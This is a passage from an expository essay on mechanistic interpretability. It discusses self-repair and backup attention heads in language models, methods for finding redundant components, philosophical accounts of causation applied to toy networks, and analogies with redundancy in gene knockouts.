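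The three smaller models repaired all of the damage. In the three larger ones, between 54% and 68% of it reached the output. One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression amounts to about 25% of the normal margin in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models overshoot by favouring the right name too strongly, and later heads correct this, whereas large models don't need the correction. Suppression and overshoot rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

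Backup heads still matter in the 12-billion-parameter model. Preventing them from responding increased the damage by 0.30, even though the attention heads outside the removed and suppressing groups had a net gain of only 0.07. The response was also spread across more heads, with 34 supplying 90% of the positive response in the largest model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. On this task, removing a part from a larger model gives a better idea of what the part was contributing, but a list of its backups would be much longer. The trend also held in OPT, another family of models. Both families are several years old, and all these measurements come from the name task.

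### Repair or by-product

Despite its name, self-repair may not involve anything in the network that detects a fault and responds to it. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but rescaling turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic, and they warn that other cases may be too. An ablation can produce a combination of internal values that no real input would produce, and training does not reward a model for handling such a state sensibly.

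If strange internal values were the whole explanation, compensation should fade when the intervention stays within the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved this signal in steps from its normal value, through neutral, to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 small units downstream, most of them single neurons. A unit that switches on when the signal fails should stay level and then jump. Instead, the contributions changed steadily:

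contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units and negative for 52 of those 68. These 52 units supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, but the relationship was no longer linear past a full reversal of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present before any part was removed. Their evidence comes from one task and from units they chose because the units' outputs relate to words for truth and falsity.

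The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond gradually as well. Gong and colleagues turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much the model lost, on average, when they also removed one backup head. The loss rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, with no threshold at which the backups start to respond.

A small change to BACKUP shows how a part can output 0 while constantly opposing another part. Let B = u − A, and keep the output as A + B. With u = 1 and nothing removed, A is 1 and B is 0. If A falls to 1/2, B rises to 1/2, and if A is removed, B is 1. Every removal gives the same result as in the original BACKUP, but B has no step that detects a failure. It always computes u − A, which is normally 0. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a "counterweight", a term that covers both this case and a head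 that pushes against the right answer and then pushes less.

The evidence favours a dependence between components that is always present over a response triggered by removing one. The compensation is still real. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the name movers alone.

### Why a model would have backups

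A finished model never loses an attention layer in ordinary use, but McGrath and colleagues suggest that the ability to compensate for such a loss may help during training. If training occasionally breaks a component, the effect would be a kind of natural dropout, and components that can cover for each other would help the model keep learning. They don't test this conjecture.

Self-repair may instead be a side effect of what the parts normally do, as a remark by Wang and colleagues implies. Training is unlikely to preserve two parts that do exactly the same thing on all text, but parts with different jobs may overlap on a narrow task. For example, the head that tracks the subjects of clauses could be useful for many other sentences and only happen to be able to supply a name in these. Robustness isn't needed to explain copy suppression either, if it normally corrects overconfident predictions.

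Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer takes a rough prediction of the next token as input and adjusts it toward a better one. On this view, an early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a name has to be copied. The first head able to copy the name does so and writes a signal that the copying is done. If we remove that head, the original signal remains in the residual stream and activates a later head that can also copy the name.

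Several observations fit this hypothesis. On general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names if an experimenter gives them the input that the name movers normally receive. And some heads do less when their own output is added to their input, as expected if that output signals to other heads that the task is done. One head in GPT-2 medium showed this clearly. But other heads do more in the same experiment, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

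The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why nothing seems to replace some heads. Rushing and Nanda report, without a systematic test, that previous-token heads and induction heads appear not to be repaired. Previous-token heads pass on information about the preceding token, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to predict whatever followed it. Measurements by Gong and colleagues on the name task are consistent with this. Removing the induction heads reduced the margin of 2.57 by 1.34, and removing the heads that steer attention away from "John" reduced it by 1.31, compared with 0.28 for the name movers. A later layer has less opportunity to compensate in a circuit whose steps must happen in a fixed order. Iterative inference may therefore describe the last step of the name task, where several heads can write the same answer, better than the earlier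 steps.

### Finding backups by removing the primaries first

If a backup matters only when another component is missing, one way to find it is to remove that component and see what becomes important. Conditional Co-Ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, starts from a set of primary components that the researcher already knows. It then removes each remaining component twice, once with the primaries present and once without them:

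score = size of its effect without the primaries − size of its effect with them

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore count most, and adding the same amount to every logit gives an effect size of zero.

In BACKUP, with A as the primary component, removing B changes nothing while A is present and lowers the output by 1 when A is gone. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives B a score of 1. A part with no connection to the output scores 0. B also scores 0 in SUM, although it supplies half of the output, because removing it lowers the output by the same amount whether or not A is present. The subtraction is meant to exclude components like this, which were already important before A was removed. In OR, B scores 1 as it does in BACKUP, so the method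 finds the redundant partner but doesn't show whether it was already active while A was present.

The theory behind the score uses interactions between parts. The interaction between two parts is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each one alone. In BACKUP this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in SUM it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. For a larger group, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the interactions of every smaller group within it. The effect of removing any set of parts is then the sum of the single effects and interactions inside that set.

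For a candidate u and three primaries, the effect of removing u after the primaries is the effect of removing all four components minus the effect of removing only the primaries. Every term that doesn't include u appears in both totals and cancels. The remaining terms are the effect of u alone, its three interactions with single primaries, three with pairs of primaries, and one with all three. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model therefore gives the sum of the seven interactions without measuring any of them separately. If u has no effect in the intact model, its score equals the size of this sum.

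Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to methods that examine one component at a time in the intact model. Let q be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are gone. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant component, and let both equal 1. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is a fixed change in the logits and n appears nowhere. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup does nothing, and neither does a small change in it. The same is true of the irrelevant component, which also has the same activation, so any score that uses only activations, gradients and single removals must rate the two equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, and removing the backup eliminates w while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing.

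When q and b are each 0 or 1, q + (1 − q)b is the OR of q and b. The "dormant" backup in the proof is active, like part B of OR, but its activity doesn't yet affect the output. The proof also doesn't cover methods that examine the wiring or compare components with each other. In GPT-2 small, such methods identify backups well without removing anything. Gong and colleagues score them by AUC, the chance that a known backup ranks above another randomly chosen head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output varies with that of the name movers gets 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gets 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

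Conditional Co-Ablation gets an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard methods that score each component in the intact model. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups are among the eight heads it ranks highest. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. Using these sets as the primaries gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the method doesn't find the backups merely because the model is damaged. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since freezing the rescaling raised the AUC to 0.983.

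The researchers then added the first eight heads on the list to a circuit that lacked the backups. Incompleteness, measured as the difference between the circuit's response and the model's when both lose the name movers, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30. This test checks the completeness criterion for only one set of removed components. A poor choice of heads can also score well, because adding the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed lowered incompleteness to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup.

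No one has labelled the backups in other models, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight of them, including Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads that the method selected, and measured the damage on repeated sequences of random tokens. The selected heads did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as ten random heads across the eight models. Removing the next ten induction heads instead did more damage than the method's selection in three models. The gradient method that had scored 0.665 on GPT-2 small did slightly better than the method on average, with a factor of 6.9 against 6.7. The method clearly finds important heads in these models, but the evidence that it works better than examining the intact model comes mainly from GPT-2 small.

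## Overdetermined and preempted causes

The name movers supply most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, yet removing them barely changes that preference. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Ablating a component applies the same test to a model, and by that test the name movers did not cause the answer. The test gives strange results like this whenever another component can take over for the one removed.

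Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. In preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. In both cases, if only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so neither throw passes the but-for test. Most people would say that both throws caused the shattering in the first case, and that only Suzy's did in the second.

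OR has the structure of the first version, because A and B are both active and either is enough. BACKUP has the structure of the second, because A produces the output and its activity keeps B at zero. A definition of cause that agrees with ordinary judgement should therefore count both A and B as causes in OR, but only A in BACKUP.

The effect also needs an exact description. Here, the effect is that the output is at least 1 when u = 1. If the effect were that the output is exactly 1, B's inactivity in BACKUP would pass the but-for test, because switching B on while A is active would raise the output to 2. In SUM, removing either part lowers the output to 1/2, so both parts are causes on every account below. But if the effect is only that the output is above zero, as when a model only has to prefer the right name, either part of SUM is enough, so SUM is also overdetermined.

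### Chains of dependence

In 1973, David Lewis published the best known counterfactual theory of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In this theory, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if *e* would occur if *c* did and would not occur if *c* did not. Lewis counts *c* as a cause of *e* if a chain of events leads from *c* to *e*, each causally depending on the one before.

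Chains of dependence don't help with OR, where the output depends on neither part. They can help with BACKUP if we add a step. Suppose A contributes to the output through a relay R, while B responds to A directly. If R alone failed, A would still be active, B would stay at 0, and the output would be 0. The output therefore depends on R, and R depends on A, so A is a cause. Path patching isolates a head's route to the logits in a similar way.

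The rock-throwing case is harder because if Suzy's rock vanished in mid-air, Billy's would still break the bottle, so no chain of dependence leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering. Lewis eventually revised the theory because of doubts about preemption, so that something could also count as a cause if it influences how or when an effect happens.

Chains create a second problem, which Mueller (2024) illustrates in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a well-known example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. By Lewis's rule, the boulder caused the hiker to survive, although the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence is not transitive, so a theory that links dependences into chains will sometimes connect an event to another that does not depend on it.

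Something similar can happen in a model when a component strongly affects a second component that matters for the output, but also triggers a third that cancels the second's effect. One set of conditions that guarantees transitivity requires that the first variable can bring about every value of the middle one, and that the middle one lies on every path to the last. Mueller thinks neural networks will rarely meet such conditions, because many components act in parallel. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer does lie on every path to the output, but it is hard to interpret.

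This matters for circuits because many searches keep a component only if changing it changes the final output. Mueller's case study starts from a circuit for continuing numbered lists such as "1, 2, 3", which Marks and colleagues found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit's nodes are features, which an auxiliary network extracts to make the model's activations easier to interpret. One feature in the fourth layer promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into it.

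Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers in any order, which fed features for increasing lists. In a parallel route, features for commas in general fed features for commas in lists of numbers. The target feature therefore seemed to respond mainly to numerical sequences, which the original circuit didn't reveal. The new search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Mueller labelled the features by hand and presents the result as an anecdote, but it shows that a circuit can correctly identify what affects the answer and still leave out how the model computed an important step.

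### Sufficient conditions

An older approach defines a cause in terms of conditions sufficient for an effect. In the 1960s J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is usually an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit doesn't start a fire by itself, but it does when there is flammable material and no sprinkler, and the fire could also have started in other ways. Legal theorists use a similar test, called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions.

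In OR, A and B are each enough for the output as long as the rest of the network is intact, so both correctly count as causes. In BACKUP, A is enough, while B being 0 adds nothing to any sufficient set. But suppose B has its own input, D, and becomes active whenever D is on and A is off. When D is on, the output is 1 whether or not A works, so D is sufficient for the output and counts as a cause even though B did nothing. Billy's throw counts as a cause for the same reason, because an accurate throw guarantees that the bottle will break, no matter whose rock arrives first.

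We can block this by applying the test one link at a time. A's activity already ensures that B is 0, so D isn't needed to explain B's value, and the chain from D to the output breaks at B.

In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) raises a different difficulty, about unequal contributions. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. By the NESS test Jane is not a cause, because every set that includes her dose and is enough to kill Bob also includes Julie's, which is enough alone. Yet if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose, most people would hesitate to say that she made no difference to what killed him. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributes as a cause.

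### Holding the backup at zero

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others, much as our toy networks do. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions. In all of them, X = x is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the effect both actually happened.
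2. For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, setting X to x′ while fixing W makes the effect disappear.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in how they let us fix W. The modified definition lets us hold these variables only at their actual values. The original definition allows other values too, but requires the effect to occur when X is back at x and W is still fixed, even if we also hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values. A version from 2005 is stricter because it also requires the effect to occur when we fix only some of W.

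| Network and candidate | What we set | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, A (original) | A to 0, B to 0 | 0 | Cause, since A = 1 with B = 0 restores the output |
| OR, A (modified) | A to 0, B held at 1 | 1 | Not a cause alone |
| OR, A and B together (modified) | Both to 0 | 0 | Cause |
| BACKUP, A (either version) | A to 0, B held at 0 | 0 | Cause |
| BACKUP, B (either version) | B to 1, A at either value | At least 1 | Not a cause |

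Under the modified definition, A and B in OR are each part of a cause, but neither is a cause alone. Halpern gives a similar example in which either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. He also gives a version with the same structure as BACKUP, where the match starts the fire only if lightning doesn't strike, and concludes that lightning alone is the cause.

Total and direct effects are special cases of this procedure. We measure a total effect when W is empty, so that everything downstream may respond, and a direct effect when W contains every other component. The modified definition also allows every choice in between, and a component is a cause if at least one choice of W reveals a dependence. For A in OR, both effects are zero, and there are no other choices of W.

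*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) applied the idea to the name task in GPT-2 small. With everything downstream free to respond, patching the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and patching the primary name movers only 0.14, so an ordinary ablation ranking would put the backups first. Averaging over different sets of downstream components held at their normal values gave the primaries a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups still score substantially because, unlike part B of BACKUP, they are partly active in the intact model.

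The modified definition can produce very many causes when there is much redundancy. Halpern discusses an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. If eight of A's voters had switched to the other candidate, A would have lost by 10 to 9, but seven switches would not have been enough. Any eight of the 17 are therefore a minimal cause, so the result has 24,310 different causes. Each of the 17 voters is part of some of these causes, so there is a single short list of parts even though there are thousands of complete causes.

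The verdicts also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In Dyrkolbotn's example, if Julie's alternative was to give no poison, changing her action alone would have saved Bob, so Jane is not even part of a cause under the modified definition. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob would also have required changing Jane's action, so Jane is part of the cause. For attention heads, the alternatives are the replacement values used in ablation. Fully ablating the stronger head may implicate only that head, even when a milder ablation would implicate the weaker head too.

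Adding variables can also change what counts as a cause. If we model the forest fire with separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", lightning and the match each become full causes under the modified definition. Halpern considers this an advantage, since someone who adds such variables presumably cares how the fire started. He thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have proved that his is right.

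### Production and switches

Other theories define causation by whether the cause produced the effect by passing something to it, rather than by what would have happened without the cause. In physical versions of this view, the cause transfers a conserved quantity such as energy. Mueller asks what that quantity could be in a transformer. One candidate is a component's addition to the residual stream, which gives the expected answer in BACKUP, where A adds 1 and B adds 0. It is less helpful in OR, where two contributions of 1 produce an output of 1, so the quantity is not conserved.

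Switches are the main reason to want more than the Halpern-Pearl definitions. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on if either circuit has current. The light will be on whichever way the switch is set. But if the switch is set to the first circuit, and we hold the second at "off" while moving the switch, neither circuit has current and the light goes out. The modified definition therefore counts the switch as a cause of the light being on. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this failure is principled, because the strategy that lets counterfactual accounts handle overdetermination and preemption also makes them get switches wrong.

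In Halpern's example, an engineer flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track, but both tracks lead to the same station. Whether flipping the switch caused the arrival depends on how the variables are chosen. It didn't if one variable records which track the train takes, but it did if each track has its own variable for whether the train is on it. Halpern would exclude the second verdict by appealing to what is normal, because it is abnormal for a train not to go left when the switch points left. A language model could similarly have a component that determines which of two heads copies a name without affecting whether the name gets copied.

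Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, propose a definition intended to handle switches, preemption and overdetermination together. X = x caused the effect if some alternative value x′ meets three conditions:

1. **Dependence.** Setting X to x′, possibly while fixing other variables, removes the effect, and no smaller set of changes would do so. The fixed variables may take any values, but they must be ones that changing X to x′ would not have altered.
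2. **Production.** There is a path from X to the effect on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of the effect.
3. **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then x′ would not have satisfied the first two conditions.

The switch fails the first condition because moving it alters both circuits, so we can't hold either fixed, and the light stays on. In OR, changing A doesn't alter B, so we may set B to 0. The output then depends on A, there are no intermediate variables to check, and A = 0 could not have produced the output. A is therefore a full cause, and so is B.

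In BACKUP, however, changing A from 1 to 0 changes B from 0 to 1. We can't hold B fixed, so the output stays at 1 and A is not a cause. With u fixed at 1, BACKUP has the same equations as an example that Lee and Bareinboim call a reduced switch, and they also conclude that the variable corresponding to A is not a cause. Part B isn't a cause either. If we make the input a variable, the definition implies that the input didn't cause the output, because every path between them goes through a part that isn't a cause. This is hard to accept, since the output is 1 when the input is 1 and 0 when the input is 0.

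The result changes if we again give B its own input, D. Changing A doesn't alter D, so we may set D to 0. The output then depends on A, which makes A the cause. D is not a cause, because B stays at 0 when we make the change and so contributes nothing to the output. Lee and Bareinboim get the right answer for Suzy and Billy this way, and they accept that telling preemption from switching depends on how we model the case. In a transformer, there is good reason to include D, because an experimenter can alter what a backup head receives from earlier layers separately from what it receives from the name movers. But two researchers who draw the same model at different levels of detail could reach opposite conclusions about A.

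An earlier production account, by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, also implies that A is not a cause in BACKUP. It requires that a cause's alternative value would not have produced the effect, but A = 0 would have produced it by activating B. Beckers later compared production only along the path by which the cause actually produced the effect. Under this version A counts as a cause, but so does the switch.

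### What single interventions miss

Mueller's main criticism of interpretability research is that testing components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, which is already near its maximum when either is active. Removing one of them will have little effect, so a search that keeps only components with large effects will discard both. The two neurons might still respond to different things, such as geographical terms and political terms, even if both help to predict the name of a country. Mueller therefore recommends testing on more varied inputs, where such neurons are more likely to behave differently.

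Mueller also says that simple ablation would reveal a preempting cause and miss only its backup. This is true when the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but not in BACKUP, where removing A changes nothing. In GPT-2 small, ablating the backups had a larger effect than ablating the primaries.

When Mueller wrote, researchers had already found preemption in large language models but had not clearly found simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller thought that parallel components would usually add up, as in SUM, so each would have an effect large enough to detect. Edin and colleagues later found something closer to OR inside attention heads. Researchers can also miss additive contributions if they apply a threshold. They would leave a component out of the circuit if its share fell just below the threshold, even if ten such components together produced the whole answer.

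### Removing parts and restoring them

Noising, which removes parts, finds different components from denoising, which restores them. We can see why by adding an AND gate to the toy networks, where A = u, B = u and the output is 1 only if A and B are both 1. As before, restoration starts from u = 0, where every network outputs 0.

| Network | Remove A | Remove B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
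| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SUM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| BACKUP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In AND, removing either part changes the output, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still missing. In OR, removing one part has no effect because the other is enough, but restoring either one changes the output. In SUM, removing or restoring either part changes the output. In BACKUP, no single removal changes the output, and A is the only part whose restoration does. The restoration result agrees with the usual judgment about preemption.

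Searches that remove parts permanently as they go behave differently. In OR, removing the first part doesn't change the output, so the search leaves it out. The second part is then necessary, so the search keeps it. In BACKUP, a search that tries A first discards A, which produced the output, and keeps B, which was inactive. If it tries B first, it keeps A. Which part appears in the explanation therefore depends on the order of the search.

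Chen and colleagues run one search by removal and another by restoration, then compare the connections each one keeps. Connections that only removal finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to additive gates like SUM. The two searches must keep about the same number of connections, or the larger search will make additive connections look like AND or OR. In BACKUP, this procedure would label A as an OR connection with no partner, which could be a useful warning that something else is being held back.

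The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the name task. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one from an OR gate did little. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and AND gates joined heads with different functions, as we would expect if the labels were right. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by removal alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On the name task, with circuits of 5,000 connections, repeated runs of one removal-based search produced circuits that differed from each other by about 510 more connections than those from its combined version.

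Chen and colleagues found no clear gain in faithfulness, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their analysis explains the lack of a gain: the smallest faithful circuit needs every connection of an AND gate but only one from each OR gate, so finding an OR gate's other connections can't improve the score. To disable the behaviour, we need to remove only one connection from each AND gate but every connection of an OR gate.

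### The cost of testing sets

Testing combinations of components would find redundant causes directly, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset in pretrained language models, but only within one chosen group of neurons at a time.

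The formal definitions of causation have the same difficulty, because checking whether one is met may require trying every set of variables that could be held fixed. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm avoids this when each variable has few direct inputs and paths are short. On random networks with at most three inputs per variable, it typically took less than a second for 20 variables, while programs for three older definitions took more than ten seconds once there were more than about 12 variables. Transformers don't have this structure, because a late component takes input from nearly every earlier one.

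The search takes far fewer runs if researchers already know the primary components. The method of Gong and colleagues then needs only two runs for each remaining head, plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 heads other than the name movers. Without such knowledge, researchers can sample sets of variables to hold fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test of whether any set of fixed variables reveals a dependence with an average over many such sets. It proves that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is a cause by Halpern's definition. A sample can still miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as trying every set.

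Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a search to propose sets of heads, moving from large sets to smaller ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for patching every head separately. Across three models and five tasks, its standard settings scored only 0.65 for how much damage removing the circuit did, compared with 0.64 for the best ranking from single heads. Starting with large sets improved the results on every model, but holding downstream heads fixed had mixed effects and lowered all three of the researchers' scores on GPT-2 and Llama. Holding components fixed therefore doesn't reliably produce better circuits, although it corrected the ranking of the name movers.

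### Two inputs that always agree

A causal test can accept a wrong explanation when the inputs are redundant, even if the network has no redundant pathways. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. It copies x₁ to a middle node, copies the middle node to the output, and ignores x₂. Someone proposes that x₂ sets the middle node, which sets the output. This explanation gives the right output on both possible inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we set the middle node to 0 or 1 in both the network and the explanation, their outputs still agree. The explanation therefore passes as a causal abstraction, although it names the wrong input. On the input (1, 0), it would predict 0, but the network would output 1.

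Adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation makes its predictions correct, but it doesn't make x₂ the input that the network used. Including such a condition is reasonable, since trained models do rely on regularities that hold almost all the time, and we can explain their typical behaviour without covering every exception. But I think a better test is to change x₂ alone, which an experimenter can do even though the inputs may always agree in the data. The output stays the same, which contradicts the explanation.

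The same test doesn't settle the OR case. Parts A and B also agree on every input, and changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. But x₂ has no route to the output, so it would have no effect whatever we did to x₁, whereas B determines the output once A is removed.

### What each account would put in a circuit

If a circuit is a list of the components that caused an output, the table below shows which components each account would include. Except where noted, the last column assumes that B has no separate input variable.

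| Account | OR | BACKUP |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lewis's chains of dependence | Nothing | A, if there is a separate step between A and the output |
| INUS and NESS conditions | A and B | A, and also B's own input if it is a variable |
| Halpern-Pearl, original | A and B, each a cause | A |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | A and B, as parts of one cause | A |
| Beckers and Vennekens | A and B, each a cause | Nothing |
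| Lee and Bareinboim | A and B, each a cause | Nothing, or A if B's own input is a variable |

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition seems the most useful of these for explaining a particular output. It matches the ordinary judgment in BACKUP, it groups the parts of OR to show that they are redundant, and researchers can test it by freezing components. Its main drawback is that a circuit may include components that only switch between equivalent routes. None of the accounts lists B as a cause in BACKUP, while the completeness criterion puts B in the same list as A. A circuit for BACKUP would be more informative if it named A as the cause and recorded separately that B takes over when A is removed.

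## Gene knockouts and the demand that causes be separable

Biologists met the same problem with genes before researchers began ablating attention heads. To find out what a gene does, they delete it (a knockout) or silence it (a knockdown) and look for a change in the organism, but often they see none. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell concluded that many living systems need a different account of causation, because experimenters can't alter their causes one at a time. If the same is true of neural networks, ablation is the wrong kind of test for them, however well it is done.

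### Two silent removals

Strand and Oftedal (2013), in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, describe an experiment on two genes in the worm *C. elegans*. The genes make the proteins GLH-1 and GLH-4, which are permanent parts of certain granules in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Silencing either gene alone had no detectable effect on egg formation, but silencing both produced 97% sterility. OR and BACKUP show the same pattern. Strand and Oftedal treat the case as preemption, with one gene as the other's backup. However, the granules normally contain both proteins, so OR may be the better comparison. The knockdowns alone can't show which comparison is right.

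In the later study *Genetic analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans GLH family of P-granule proteins*, Spike, Meyer and colleagues (2008) deleted the genes and found that losing GLH-1 alone does cause sterility, mainly at higher temperatures. According to the review *RNA Helicase Vasa as a Multifunctional Conservative Regulator of Gametogenesis in Eukaryotes*, worms with no GLH-1 are completely sterile at 26 °C, but most GLH-1 mutants are fertile between 16 and 24.5 °C. Worms lacking both GLH-1 and GLH-4 are practically sterile at any temperature they can survive. GLH-4 is therefore only a partial substitute for GLH-1, and a test at one moderate temperature could easily miss what GLH-1 does.

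The other standard example is the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. By Strand and Oftedal's count, researchers blocked 48 reactions one at a time and found only seven essential for growth. Of the other 41, 32 reduced growth by less than 5%. This sounds like a laboratory experiment, but it was a simulation. Edwards and Palsson (2000), in *The Escherichia coli MG1655 in silico metabolic genotype*, represented the cell's metabolism as a matrix S, with a row for each of 436 substances and a column for each of 720 reactions. If the vector v lists the rates of the reactions, then

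S · v = 0

means that the cell uses up every substance as fast as it makes or absorbs it. Many sets of rates satisfy this equation, so a program picks the one that gives the most growth. To delete a gene, the researchers set the rate of its reaction to zero and let the program choose again.

In the intact simulation, a pathway that begins with the enzyme G6PD supplied 66% of the cell's NADPH, a molecule that cells need to build fats and DNA. Laboratory estimates were 20–50%. Without G6PD, the simulated cell made NADPH by a second route, and growth stayed at 99% of normal. When the researchers also removed an enzyme on that route, the cell used a third, and growth was 92% of normal.

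The predictions about which mutants can grow agreed with laboratory results in 68 of 79 cases, and real bacteria without G6PD do grow on glucose. As with GLH-1, the results depend on the conditions. *Metabolic flux balance analysis and the in silico analysis of Escherichia coli* (2000) lists seven gene products as essential with oxygen and 15 without it. The simulation is good evidence that *E. coli* can do without most of these reactions, but weak evidence about how a real cell responds to a deletion, because the program assumes that the cell finds the best alternative. In the simulation, a deletion also changes only the rates and leaves S the same.

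### Spares, substitutes and reorganisation

Biologists use the term "redundancy" when a similar part, such as a duplicate gene, can do a missing part's job. In 2001, Edelman and Gally used "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that perform the same function. *Networked buffering* adds that degenerate parts behave alike only under some conditions. Four of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small fit this description because they can supply the right name on this task but normally do something different from the name movers.

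In reorganisation, the relations between the remaining parts change. *Robustness and Modularity*, by Boone, compares a petrol engine with a spare carburettor to one that turns itself into a diesel engine when its spark plugs fail. Boone thinks some biological systems reorganise in something like the second way.

Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, use the broader term "distributed robustness" for systems that survive damage even though no two parts do the same job. One of their examples is the development of the vulva, the worm's egg-laying organ. A chemical signal normally causes three of six candidate cells to form it. The proteins GAP-1 and SLI-1 both weaken the cells' response to the signal, but at different steps. Deleting either one doesn't change the final pattern of cells, but deleting both causes too many cells to become vulval tissue.

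Neither protein is a spare for the other. Deleting one probably has no visible effect because the number of cells stays at three over a wide range of signal strengths. Suppose the normal strength is 1, each deletion adds 0.3, and extra cells appear above 1.5. One deletion raises the signal to 1.3, which produces no extra cells, and two raise it to 1.6, which does. These results follow the same pattern as OR, although each protein always affects the signal. A biologist who measured the signal instead of counting cells would see a change after either deletion. Similarly, a test that records only whether a language model's top answer is still right can miss a component's contribution to the logits.

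Measuring other outputs also helps. The philosopher Arnon Levy points out that a substitute pathway may preserve a function but have different side effects from the normal pathway, as in *E. coli*. This may be common. Andreas Wagner argues from large gene-deletion studies that distributed robustness contributes at least as much as duplicate genes to organisms' tolerance of mutations.

Evolutionary theory may also help explain why models have backups. Félix and Wagner report that high robustness readily evolves only against frequent disturbances. Robustness to mutation may instead be a by-product of robustness to noise and environmental change, or may exist because there are many ways to build the same trait. Models don't evolve, but the analogy suggests that self-repair is also a by-product, at least in models trained without dropout, because nothing is ablated during their training.

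### Mitchell's argument against modularity

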